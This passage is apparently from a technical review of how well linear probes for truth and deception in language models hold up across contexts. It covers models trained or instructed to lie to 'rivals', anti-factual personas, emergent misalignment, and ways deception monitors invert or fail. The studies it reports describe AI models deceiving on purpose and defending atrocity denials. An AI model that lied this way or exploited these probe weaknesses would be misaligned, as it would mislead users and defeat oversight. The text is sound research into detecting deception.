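The probe's AUROC for truth on rival trials and its AUROC for the prescribed answer on the same trials therefore add up to exactly one. Suppose one rival trial has a true bit of 1 and another has a true bit of 0. If the trial with the 1 scores higher, the probe has ranked the pair correctly for truth and wrongly for the prescribed answer. If it scores lower, the reverse holds, and a tie counts as half for each. Every pair contributes one point in total, so an AUROC of 0.1 for truth is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer.

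The labelled equation can be extended so that the expected reading is a + c·y + d·z, where y is the truth and z is the prescribed answer, each coded as +1 or −1. With allies, z equals y, so the slope on truth is c + d. Ally trials therefore can't distinguish a probe that tracks only the truth (c = 2, d = 0) from one that tracks only the prescribed answer (c = 0, d = 2), because both have a slope of 2. With rivals, z equals −y, so the slope is c − d, which is 2 for the first probe and −2 for the second.

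An inverted probe can therefore be interpreted in two ways that predict the same readings. It may measure truth with a loading that has changed sign, which would be a failure of metric invariance. Or it may measure the prescribed answer with a loading that never changed, in which case it is invariant but measures the wrong thing.

Jayabahu tested the argument on models trained with rewards to play the game. These models earned +1 for a truthful answer to an ally and −1 for a false one, and +1.5 for a false answer to a rival and −2 for a truthful one. Other models received only an instruction to deceive rivals. For each model, Jayabahu fitted one probe to predict the true bit from ally trials alone and another from ally and rival trials together, calling the second method mixed fitting. The table gives the probes' AUROCs for truth on new rival trials at the last layer.

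| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-only fitting | Mixed fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained, three runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

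In the reward-trained Gemma model, the ally-only probe ranked almost every pair of rival trials backwards, although the true bit could still be decoded from the activations. The inversion develops in the later layers. In one run, the probe worked in the earlier layers, but its score fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and reached zero by layer 29 of 42.

The models in the last two rows are an exception. They told allies the truth but gave every rival the same value, whatever the secret bit was, so about half their answers to rivals were false without any skill at deceiving. Probes fitted only to their ally trials did not invert on rival trials, even though the prescribed answer there was still the opposite of the truth. So a probe fitted to ally trials does not always follow the prescribed answer, and we can't predict from the argument alone when it will. The probe might instead track the model's actual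 answer. Jayabahu could have distinguished the two by looking at trials on which the model made mistakes, but the published results don't include that comparison.

Part of the gain from mixed fitting may come from more training data, since the mixed probes trained on about 700 examples and the ally-only probes on about 350. Mixed fitting also needs labeled deceptive examples, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probes' results on new ally trials. The experiment shows that truth can be decoded on rival trials, but it does not establish that one frozen probe decodes it correctly in both roles, which configural invariance would require.

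The main limitation is that the system prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. In another version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. With an instructed Gemma model, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas the bit was readable by layer 4 when the prompt stated it. This delay is evidence against simple copying from the prompt. But none of the models deceived reliably in this version, and the ally-only probe inverted less severely, to 0.374 in one Gemma run.

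Jayabahu doesn't claim that perfect aliasing caused the failures other researchers have reported. The problem does not depend on reward training, since prompt variants of a single instructed model could produce an apparent inversion when Jayabahu refitted the probe for each variant.

An earlier study, *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), trained probes to predict whether a model would output "True" or "False" under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. The probes were accurate under all three, and the paper concluded that the model's factual signal survives a deceptive instruction. However, if the model obeys the deceptive instruction, its output is the opposite of the truth on every statement. A probe that predicts the output then also predicts the truth with the sign reversed, so its accuracy can't show which of the two the model represents.

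Many deception probes train on pairs of instructions, one honest and one deceptive, with the instruction as the label. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often this label agrees with actual lying, on questions where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie:

γ = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d is the share of answers under each instruction that are lies. If a model never lies under the honest instruction and always lies under the deceptive one, γ = 1, which is perfect aliasing again. Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time under one honest instruction and 68.8% under its deceptive counterpart, so γ was about 0.785.

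Only trials where the two labels disagree can show which one a probe tracks, and these become rarer as the model obeys more often. If the labels agree in 75% of trials (γ = 0.75), a researcher needs 100 trials to expect 25 disagreements. If they agree in 99%, the researcher needs 2,500. In a related control, Jayabahu inserted responses that stated no value and so could not be lies. Probes still distinguished the honest instruction from the deceptive one, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.95 on new trials and new wordings, so a high score at separating the two instructions doesn't show that a probe detects lying.

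### Anti-factual personas

Von Klinski and colleagues studied ordinary sentences about real facts, whereas Jayabahu's game uses one-letter answers about an arbitrary bit. Their dataset has 8,916 responses to 1,486 questions, with one truthful and one false answer to each question from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The false answers come from 15 anti-factual personas, whose beliefs contradict established facts. Five are real-world personas, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer. Five are fictional, including a wizard from Harry Potter and a Party member from *1984*, and five are historical, such as a phrenologist and a Ptolemaic astronomer.

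The system prompts are short ("You are a staunch flat-earther.") and don't tell the model how to answer any question. A language model screened the answers, and the first author then checked every remaining question by hand. The models generated the answers themselves (on-policy), whereas an earlier experiment by Sturgeon and colleagues placed the false statements in the user's turn.

In the on-policy test, the system prompt alone predicts the label, because every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt. The researchers' shared-persona prefill test removes this clue by putting both answers under the persona prompt. The false answers keep their original prompt, so their probe readings don't change, and any difference between the two tests comes from the true answers.

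They evaluated eight prior probes, or nine counting a version of the simple truth probe that they adapted to the chat format. Most were described earlier. The others include a direction that Zou and colleagues derived from instructions to be honest or untruthful. For a follow-up probe, Cooney and colleagues ask the model "Did you lie?" after each answer and read the activations at its reply. A self-description probe contrasts "yes" and "no" as answers to "Are you being deceptive?"

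Three further tests set truth against one variable at a time:

- For likelihood, the model sees 16 rounds of a quiz whose scoring rule rewards wrong answers. Most of the earlier answers are wrong, so in round 17 the wrong answer is the likelier one.
- For the persona's belief, the model plays a character such as Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt adds that the answer may agree or disagree with her.
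- For compliance, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, say, and the correct sum appears in parentheses while a wrong one appears in square brackets.

The results for Llama 3.3 70B are below, as AUROCs for truth.

| Probe | On-policy | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Truth probe on simple facts | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
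| Truth probe, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructed-honesty probe | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Zou honesty direction | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play deception probe | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Paired-response lie detector | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
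| Single-pair probe | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Self-description probe | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

The follow-up probe and the paired-response lie detector score almost the same on the on-policy test, at 0.901 and 0.906. Under the shared persona prompt, the lie detector's score barely changes, while the follow-up probe's falls to 0.328. A developer who had run only the on-policy test would have had no reason to prefer one over the other.

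The follow-up probe scored 0.991 when the researchers placed both answers under the assistant prompt, where the false ones are out of place. This suggests that its results under a persona prompt, where the true answers are out of place, aren't simply due to probes working badly on text the model didn't write. The probe ranks true answers above false ones under the assistant prompt and generally does the opposite under a persona prompt, so b_g is positive in the first context and negative in the second. As in Jayabahu's game, the probe may be measuring truth with a loading that changes sign, or something else that agrees with truth only when the assistant is speaking.

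The separate tests help narrow down what that might be, but they don't settle it. On Llama the follow-up probe fails only the compliance test, which suggests that it scores breaking an instruction as a kind of lie. But the paired-response lie detector has the lowest compliance score of all, 0.032, and still does well under the shared persona prompt, so obeying a rule about brackets may be a poor stand-in for staying in character. On Gemma 4 the follow-up probe scores at least 0.990 on all three separate tests but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt, and von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders probably remain to be found.

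Their new probe learns from simple facts, as the truth probe does, and from "forced-opposite" questions. For example, the system prompt says to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data contain both replies, and "Yes" counts as honest even though it disobeys the system prompt and is much less likely. This breaks the usual link between truth, compliance and likelihood, much as mixed fitting does in Jayabahu's game.

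The researchers point out that this training makes the perfect scores on the compliance and likelihood tests unsurprising. The score of 0.976 under the shared persona prompt is more informative, because the training data contain no personas. The forced-opposite questions appear to be responsible for the high scores. Without them, essentially the same probe scores 0.885 under the shared persona prompt and 0.105 on compliance.

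The new probe is less reliable on some models and characters. Under the shared persona prompt, it averages 0.988 on Gemma 4 but 0.900 on Gemma 3, where it scores only 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard. It scores lowest on fictional personas in all three models. The researchers suggest that facts about well-documented fictional worlds may be entangled with facts about the real world.

For configural invariance, this is good evidence that many existing probes do not measure default belief in both contexts, and moderate evidence that a better-designed probe can. However, all the conversations had a single turn, and each persona came from a system prompt. A model that drifts into a persona over forty turns might produce quite different activations.

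### One deception variable or several

Deception probes may not track a single variable to begin with, because "deception" covers outright lies, omissions, bluffs and much else. If a model represents these differently, the same probes may track one variable when the model bluffs and another when it leaves something out.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue that deception probes track several variables. They trained about 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the set of true facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUROC, and none of the other factors explained more than 3%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

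This shows that the wording of the instruction largely determines which probe a researcher gets. It doesn't show that deception has several variables, because a single variable could be easier to find with some wordings than with others. The share of variance each factor explains also depends on how widely the researchers varied it, and sets of short factual statements may resemble one another more than the instructions do.

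The better evidence comes from matching probes to kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 types, including evasion, bluff and forgery, and tested the probes on ten datasets. A standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement raised this by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108. Part of the larger gain is luck, because they chose and scored each winning probe on the same data. But when they picked the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance.

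They also generated a test set for each type. The matching probe ranked in the top three on 8 of the 16 sets, compared with about three expected from random ordering, and it beat the standard probe on 12. However, several of the sets were easy for many probes, and the researchers accept that the probes partly detect a shared signal of deceptive intent.

Correlations between the probes support the same conclusion. Six probes, including evasion and exaggeration, had an average correlation of about 0.85. Six others averaged 0.53, and the counterfeit probe fit in neither group. Seven control probes, built from harmless contrasts such as joking and role-play, formed their own group. This resembles a factor analysis with several factors, but the researchers pooled all the evaluation data. As in Meredith's pooled data from men and women, some of the groups may reflect differences between the datasets.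 Testing configural invariance would mean calculating the correlations within each context and checking whether the same groups appear.

In one of their examples, a system prompt makes the model a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The standard probe flags the truthful reply as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions to tell overt lies does not. The researchers suggest that the standard probe may flag the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, some of the apparent variety in deception comes from probes tracking different variables in the same answer.

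Most of these probes are trained on lies that a prompt asked for, but a deployed model may lie without being asked. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds of lie in Llama-3.1-70B. In the instructed scenarios, the prompt told the model to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous ones, it only gave the model a reason to deceive. The deception directions from the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Identical directions would have a similarity of 1, and unrelated ones about 0.01.

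Probes transferred in both directions. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, while the best AUROC in the other direction was 0.918. Luikham suggests this difference arose because spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, or because its noisier labels kept the probe from relying on features of one setting. A judge model labelled the spontaneous answers by reading them, whereas the prompt determined the labels of the instructed answers. Another possible explanation, based on Jayabahu's argument, is that a probe trained on the instructed answers could partly learn to recognise the instruction, which is absent from the spontaneous scenarios.

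Luikham also trained classifiers to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. The one trained on instructed deception recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but 99.5% of honest answers. This may reflect a configural failure, in which the variable is missing from spontaneous deception, but it could also occur if all the scores had shifted towards honesty. Accuracy depends on thresholds as well as on structure, so the result can't distinguish between these explanations. It also comes from only one model.

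The gap can be much wider. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a lie detector recognised prompted lies almost perfectly but performed at or near chance on spontaneous ones, although the lies it missed were subtle.

Nyoma (2026) argues in *Rift* for a substantially shared geometry of deception. Activations from different models aren't directly comparable, so Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the same model's activations for 48 neutral prompts. A probe trained on these descriptions in one model family detected lies in another with an average AUROC of 0.933. The average was 0.821 when the method of eliciting lies also changed, from role-play to a bluffing game.

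*Rift* includes a control that the other studies lack. Nyoma trained one small model to lie only when it saw a trigger, and another, the "naive liar", to give the same wrong answers without ever learning the right ones. A measure of how widely activations spread across directions was 2.1 to 2.3 times as high for the triggered lies as for the naive liar's answers. Since both models gave the same wrong answers, being wrong can't explain the difference. However, the control applies to this measure of spread, not to the probe that transferred between families.

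The transfer result has weaker controls. The prompts that elicited lies were longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma lengthened the honest prompts with filler, transfer persisted between Qwen and SmolLM2 but collapsed or reversed in pairings with Phi-3. Filler had an unusually large effect on Phi-3's activations, so Nyoma treats that case as unresolved. All the lies were instructed, and the models in this test had fewer than four billion parameters. Because both the role-play and the bluffing prompt asked for something false, a variable like "this prompt calls for a falsehood" could produce much of the transfer. The method also rescales the descriptions within each model, which removes differences in zero point and unit, so the result cannot show whether the higher levels of invariance hold. It supports, at most, a common variable across ways of lying.

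These findings conflict less than they seem to. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general and specific directions coexist in the same activations. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as logical, fictional and ethical truth, worked well on the others. But they scored only about 0.55, little better than chance, on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all of these together did well on each of them. So a probe's failure to transfer shows that it didn't find a general direction, but one may still exist.

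Ying and colleagues also removed the general directions and found that the remaining activations still contained directions that worked in one domain and failed in the others. Their account fits Natarajan's matched probes and Luikham's partial overlap, and it is compatible with the common variable Nyoma reports. It also suggests that whether deception is one variable or several depends on which directions a given set of probes reads.

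This result is only partly encouraging for invariance. The jointly trained probe's training data included examples from every domain the researchers tested, and they warn that a broadly trained detector may still miss a new kind of deception. A common direction may exist for all the contexts that matter, but a given frozen probe may not align with it.

### The flat-earther's answer

All of these tests assume a definition of what the probe should measure. Suppose a model has the system prompt "You are a staunch flat-earther" and a user asks whether the Earth is round. The model says it is flat. This answer is a lie if judged by the model's default belief, but sincere if judged by the persona's.

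The data don't show which view is right. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions on which the persona and the facts disagree, so the two labels are exact opposites under the shared persona prompt, and a probe's AUROCs for them again add up to one. For the flat-earther on Llama, their new probe scores 0.992 as a measure of default belief and 0.008 as a measure of the persona's belief. The follow-up probe fails as a detector of false content, averaging 0.328 across all the personas, but it is a mediocre detector of statements that the character wouldn't believe, averaging 0.672.

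To show which variable a probe follows, a test could include questions where the persona's beliefs match the facts and questions where they don't. A flat-earther persona would agree that Paris is in France but not that the Earth is round. With enough questions of both kinds under the same persona prompt, a regression could estimate separate slopes for truth and for the persona's belief.

The regression still wouldn't determine which slope is the right one. Von Klinski and colleagues choose default belief for safety reasons. This seems right for a monitor that protects users from misinformation, particularly when the operator wrote the system prompt and the user can't see it. It seems less suitable for a monitor meant to detect a model with its own reasons to deceive, because the monitor would raise an alarm whenever somebody asked for a villain's speech or a flat-earth sketch.

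Ying and colleagues make the opposite choice in one of their datasets, where they tell the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the listener expects falsehoods from such a person, the researchers count a true statement as the lie. A probe trained on these examples alone scores about 0.28 on some ordinary true and false statements. Their jointly trained probe has to treat a true statement as honest in most contexts but as a lie in this one, so it can't purely measure default belief, however general its direction. Comparing its readings with those of the probe from von Klinski and colleagues would be a mistake.

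The choice also affects what a comparison between turn 1 and turn 40 can show. Researchers measure default belief outside the conversation under study, so it stays the same for a given statement at every turn and under every persona. Any statement with a clear default belief can therefore serve as an anchor item, because a change in its reading has to come from the measure. But a reviewer who wants to know whether forty turns of argument have made the model less sure of its answer needs to know what the model believes at turn 40. A perfectly invariant probe of default belief would give the same reading at both turns, even if the model's current belief had changed.

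## Whether the probe direction and its scale stay the same

A probe may track the same variable in two contexts but respond to it more strongly in one. Metric invariance requires a one-unit change in the construct to move the reading by the same amount in every context, such as at turn 1 and turn 40, or with and without a persona. This means b_g in the labelled equation must be equal across contexts.

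### What determines the loading

Let δ_g be the average activation of true statements in context g minus the average activation of false ones. The probe is linear, so the gap between the average readings is w·δ_g, and b_g is half of that:

b_g = ½ w·δ_g = ½ |w| |δ_g| cos θ_g

The bars denote length, and θ_g is the angle between the probe's weights w and δ_g. With a frozen probe, a context can lower b_g by bringing true and false statements closer together, or by turning the difference between them away from w. A change at right angles to w does not affect b_g.

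Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, told four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute statements, with and without an accompanying passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activation before the false completion from the activation before the true one, then compared the resulting vectors with and without the passage. The angle between these vectors was almost 90 degrees in early layers and much smaller in the middle layers, though it never reached zero. In the last layer, the passage multiplied the squared length by 0.85 to 1.34 on average, depending on the model and dataset, which corresponds to a vector roughly 8% shorter to 16% longer.

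This experiment is weaker evidence about truth than it appears. For any one statement, the truth label only sets the sign of both vectors, so swapping every label would leave the angle and the ratio unchanged. The experiment shows how a passage changes the difference between supporting and refuting a statement, but a probe trained on truth might respond to something other than that difference.

### Cosine similarity as evidence

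Researchers often fit a probe in each of two contexts and compare the probes' directions by cosine similarity. This comparison can mislead, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, each varying independently around its average with a standard deviation of 1. In context A, true statements average (2, 2) and false ones average (−2, −2). One probe reads only the first number, and another only the second. Their directions are at a right angle, but both probes have an AUROC of 0.998 because either number alone separates true statements from false ones.

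In context B the averages are (2, −2) for true statements and (−2, 2) for false ones. In context C they are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The table gives b_g for each probe, with the AUROC in brackets. Each probe has a weight vector of length 1, and the diagonal probe weighs both numbers equally.

| Probe | Context A | Context B | Context C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, first number | 2 (0.998) | 2 (0.998) | 1 (0.921) |
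| Frozen, second number | 2 (0.998) | −2 (0.002) | 1 (0.921) |
| Frozen, diagonal | 2.83 (>0.999) | 0 (0.500) | 1.41 (0.977) |
| Refitted in each context | 2.83 (>0.999) | 2.83 (>0.999) | 1.41 (0.977) |

Between A and B, the refitted direction turns by 90 degrees. The first frozen probe keeps the same loading, the second probe's loading changes sign, and the diagonal probe's loading falls to zero. Between A and C, the refitted direction stays the same, but every loading halves. Metric invariance can therefore hold for a given frozen probe when the cosine between refitted probes is 0, and fail when it is 1.

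Real models also have several perpendicular directions that work as probes. Ying and colleagues removed the direction of their jointly trained probe from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until they had five perpendicular directions that each separated true from false with high accuracy across the domains.

Ordinary cosine also gives every dimension equal weight, although activations barely vary along most of them. In a follow-up, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, recommend weighting the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations in the new context. For directions u and v, the weighted cosine is

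u·Σv / √((u·Σu)(v·Σv))

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' readings on those data. The first-number and second-number probes in context A have an ordinary cosine of 0 but a weighted cosine of 0.8.

Across three models and 24 datasets, the weighted cosine between a transferred probe and one trained on the target data predicted the transferred probe's AUROC with an R² of at least 0.93 in every condition. For the ordinary cosine, R² fell as low as 0.06. The researchers prove that when the classes are balanced and the readings are normally distributed, the weighted cosine and AUROC both depend on the ratio of b_g to the noise, in such similar ways that the relationship between them is nearly linear. R² dropped to 0.79 when the reference probe used the difference of means.

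The weighted cosine is a better guide to transfer, but it can't establish metric invariance either, because a correlation stays the same when every reading in one set doubles. It also requires labelled data from the new context, which is enough to calculate b_g directly.

### Frozen and refitted probes

A frozen probe's AUROC shows whether the old direction still ranks statements correctly in a new context, while a refitted probe's AUROC shows only that some direction works there.

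Refitting a probe for each group is like freeing the loadings in a factor model, since nothing forces the unit to stay the same. But refitting is more permissive, because a factor analyst who frees the loadings still gives both groups the same questionnaire, while refitting a probe amounts to writing a new one for each group. Logistic regression also fits the length of w to the training data. If every activation shrank by half, the refitted weights would roughly double and the readings would look the same, so a halved loading would go unnoticed.

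Jayabahu compared refitting a probe for each system prompt with keeping one probe fixed, using the secret-bit game, in which a model should tell allies the truth and lie to rivals. The system prompt for Llama-3.1-8B varied across 14 versions, while the model weights stayed the same. Probes refitted to each version's ally trials had AUROCs for truth on rival trials ranging from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted under a fifteenth prompt and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same 14 versions.

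On the variant where the refitted probe scored 0.080, the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same trials, and both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. With only the refitted probes, a researcher might have concluded that certain wordings reverse the model's representation of truth. How often the model lied doesn't explain the spread in refitted scores either. Two variants produced lies on 80.3% and 80.5% of rival trials, yet their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

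The frozen probe's results are good evidence that its loading kept its sign, but not that it stayed the same size. If the readings are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.986 corresponds to a b_g of about 1.55 noise standard deviations, and 0.875 to about 0.81. The loading could therefore have halved between prompts, or the noise could have doubled.

Refitting a probe is sometimes better than keeping it frozen. Jayabahu also fitted a probe to both roles when the prompt stated the bit, then applied it unchanged to a reward-trained Gemma model that had to infer the bit. The frozen probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24, so the information was available, but the bit could no longer be decoded correctly along the original direction.

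The cosines predicted these results poorly. At the last layer, the cosine between the probe fitted to allies alone and the one fitted to both roles was 0.53 in the reward-trained Gemma model and 0.59 in the Mistral model. Yet the ally-only probe inverted on rival trials in the Gemma model but not in the Mistral model.

A frozen probe that fails at turn 40 may be failing because of the amount of text before the statement, whatever that text says. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a study of how models adapt to tuned prompts, includes a probe that scored between 0.77 and 0.83 under its original prompt and between 0.16 and 0.73 after the adaptation. Padding of the same length caused a similar decline. By contrast, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes probes that keep working in a further-trained model even though the fitted direction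 has rotated.

### Historical personas and emergent misalignment

The most detailed evidence on personas comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, June 2026), which tested whether a model that plays a historical figure also comes to represent that figure's beliefs as true. The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and 15 personas. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were types such as a Victorian spiritualist.

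For each persona, the researchers generated 120 "era-believed" statements, which are false but which the person would probably have accepted. For Darwin, one such statement is that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They also generated 120 "era-false" statements on similar topics, which are false and which the person would have rejected. Since both sets are false, a truth probe should rate them about equally unless the persona's beliefs affect its readings.

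They changed the models in five ways:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, era, manner and knowledge.
- In-context learning placed up to 32 biographical questions and answers before the statement, without naming the character.
- Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character.
- Open Character Training taught the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character, then trained it on self-descriptions in the character's voice.
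- Emergent misalignment came from training on a narrow set of harmful examples, in this case bad medical advice, which makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations too.

The last method doesn't involve a historical persona, so the researchers tested it on other false claims, such as denials of historical atrocities. In the role-play, Llama identified itself as the character every time with the system prompt, 98.4% of the time after persona fine-tuning, and 50.4% of the time with 32 biographical facts.

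The probe was a logistic regression trained on Marks and Tegmark's simple true and false statements. Prompts leave the model's weights unchanged, so for those the researchers kept the original probe. For the fine-tuned models they trained a new one on each model's activations. To compare the results, they put the readings on a common scale:

z = (s − F) / (T − F)

F and T are the average readings for false and true reference statements in the same model, so a typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. A rise, or "lift", of 0.28 means a claim's score moved 28% of the way from the typical false score to the typical true one.

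The table shows the results for the three kinds of training on Llama. The cosines compare the original probe with the retrained one at layer 56. The last two columns come from behavioural tests described below.

| Training | Lift | Cosine | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 0.82 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 0.40 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
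| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 0.58 | 56% | 82% |

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play changes what a model says but has little effect on what it represents as true, that emergent misalignment changes both, and that character training falls in between. The evidence for the first part is fairly good, but the three increases are not the same quantity. The +0.05 is the change in era-believed statements alone. The +0.124 is how much more the era-believed statements rose than the era-false ones, measured at layer 30. That difference was +0.201 at layer 56, and persona fine-tuning produced no comparable difference. The +0.28 averages two kinds of claim, denials of atrocities and praise for the people responsible, while ordinary factual falsehoods rose by only 0.01. The ranking of character training and emergent misalignment therefore compares different statements as well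 as different training.

Between layers 24 and 30, the original probe's ranking of true and false statements falls to chance when the statements appear in chat format, so the layer 56 results deserve more weight.

In the prompted models, era-believed statements rose relative to era-false ones on the probe's own scale, by 0.86 at layer 56 with the system prompt and by 0.46 with 32 biographical facts. Some of this effect doesn't depend on the persona, because at layer 30 facts about other characters produced a gap of 0.67 and encyclopedia-style facts of similar length produced 0.33, compared with 0.88 for matching facts. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only the matching facts produced a positive gap.

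On the same uncalibrated scale, persona fine-tuning had a larger effect than character training (0.93 versus 0.56). After calibration, character training has the larger effect, so the ranking depends on the unit.

### Two cosines for persona fine-tuning

Sturgeon and colleagues compare the original probe with probes retrained on persona-fine-tuned models. They report a cosine of 0.97 at layer 30 for 30 personas, including fictional and contemporary ones, and 0.82 at layer 56 for the 15 historical personas.

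At layer 56, the cosine is 0.58 for emergent misalignment and 0.82 for role-play, which correspond to rotations of about 55 and 35 degrees. The researchers instead compare the 0.58 with a role-play cosine of 0.97 from a different layer, or about 14 degrees, to argue that emergent misalignment is different in kind from role-play. Character training turned the direction furthest, by about 66 degrees, but produced a smaller lift than emergent misalignment, so the amount of rotation is evidently a poor guide to how much the readings change.

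Two probes can give different readings even when the cosine between their directions is 0.97. At layer 30, the researchers scored 14,400 statements with each combination of original or fine-tuned model and original or retrained probe. The original probe's average reading fell from −0.891 in the original model to −1.242 in the fine-tuned models. Switching to the retrained probes lowered the average further, to −1.606. Someone who retrained the probe after fine-tuning would therefore record a fall of 0.715, about half of it caused by the change of probe. For the Darwin model, the two probes still ranked the statements almost identically (rank correlation 0.99).

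### One model, three answers

Character training gives the clearest indication of a change in scale. Sturgeon and colleagues measured the gap between era-believed and era-false statements in three ways, varying the probe's direction and the source of the reference values F and T.

| Probe direction | Source of F and T | Llama, layer 56 | Qwen, layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original model | +0.04 | +0.05 |
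| Original | Character-trained model | +0.39 | +0.08 |
| Retrained | Character-trained model | +0.201 | +0.089 |

The first two rows use the same direction, and a constant shift in all the readings would cancel out of the gap, so the difference between the rows comes from the distance between F and T. If era-believed and era-false statements had exactly equal averages before training, the increase from 0.04 to 0.39 would mean that the original probe separated true from false reference statements only about a tenth as much in the character-trained Llama. The two averages were close but not equal, so the actual factor could be quite different. Still, this looks like a large failure of metric invariance on Llama and a much smaller one on Qwen. This is an interpretation, since Sturgeon and colleagues did not set out to test invariance and describe the low frozen reading as probably a calibration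 issue.

All three Llama figures are positive, which supports the claim that character training raises probe scores for era-believed statements, but they vary too much to show whether the effect is negligible or substantial. To check whether the retrained probe was merely detecting historical topics, the researchers also removed the direction that best distinguished era-believed from era-false statements. After the removal, 61% of the gap remained on Llama and 78% on Qwen.

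For emergent misalignment, freezing the probe and its calibration had the opposite effect. Readings on denials of atrocities rose by 0.29 with the retrained probe and by 0.48 with the original probe and calibration, so retraining can't have created the whole rise. The larger figure isn't necessarily the better estimate, however, because with a frozen calibration, any general rise in the readings looks like greater belief.

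### Checking the readings against behaviour

Sturgeon and colleagues also looked for signs of belief in the models' behavior. In one test, they placed a false claim in the assistant's turn, replied that many experts disagreed, and recorded how often the model defended the claim. In another, they followed the claim with a question whose answer depended on it and recorded whether the model reasoned as if the claim were true.

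After persona fine-tuning, Llama usually retracted the character's false beliefs, often while still speaking in character, but it defended 64.9% of the true claims the character would have accepted. After character training, it defended 62% of era-believed claims and only 13.5% of era-false ones. It was also 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original model to deny modern truths. This selectivity is hard to explain by a change in the probe's scale alone, and it is the best reason to think that character training changed something about belief.

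The behavioural evidence is less specific for the emergently misaligned models, which defended false claims at high rates in every category, including ordinary facts where the probe's readings had barely moved. Across the 13 categories, the correlation between lift and defence was about 0.47, which could easily be chance with so few categories, and the correlation between lift and downstream reasoning was about zero. The models may simply have become more likely to defend whatever they had just said.

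The researchers also compared readings and behaviour statement by statement in the persona-fine-tuned models. Within a persona, the correlation between a statement's reading and whether the model defended it averaged 0.21, and it was positive for 14 of the 15 personas. The defence rate rose from roughly 7% for statements one standard deviation below the average reading to 27% for those one standard deviation above. The link is real, but it accounts for only about 4% of the variation. It may be weak partly because each statement had a single sampled reply and because the readings came from layer 30. The correlation fell to 0.15 when the researchers used the change in each reading instead of its level, and there was no such link under emergent misalignment.

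These checks support the view that the readings have something to do with belief, but a correlation can't validate the unit.

### What calibration takes for granted

Calibrating to a false-to-true scale corrects for a change in loading but doesn't test whether the loading has changed. In terms of the labelled equation, F is a_g − b_g and T is a_g + b_g, so z = (s − a_g + b_g)/(2b_g). The formula removes differences in a_g and b_g, provided the reference statements are valid anchor items, meaning that the model's beliefs about them haven't changed.

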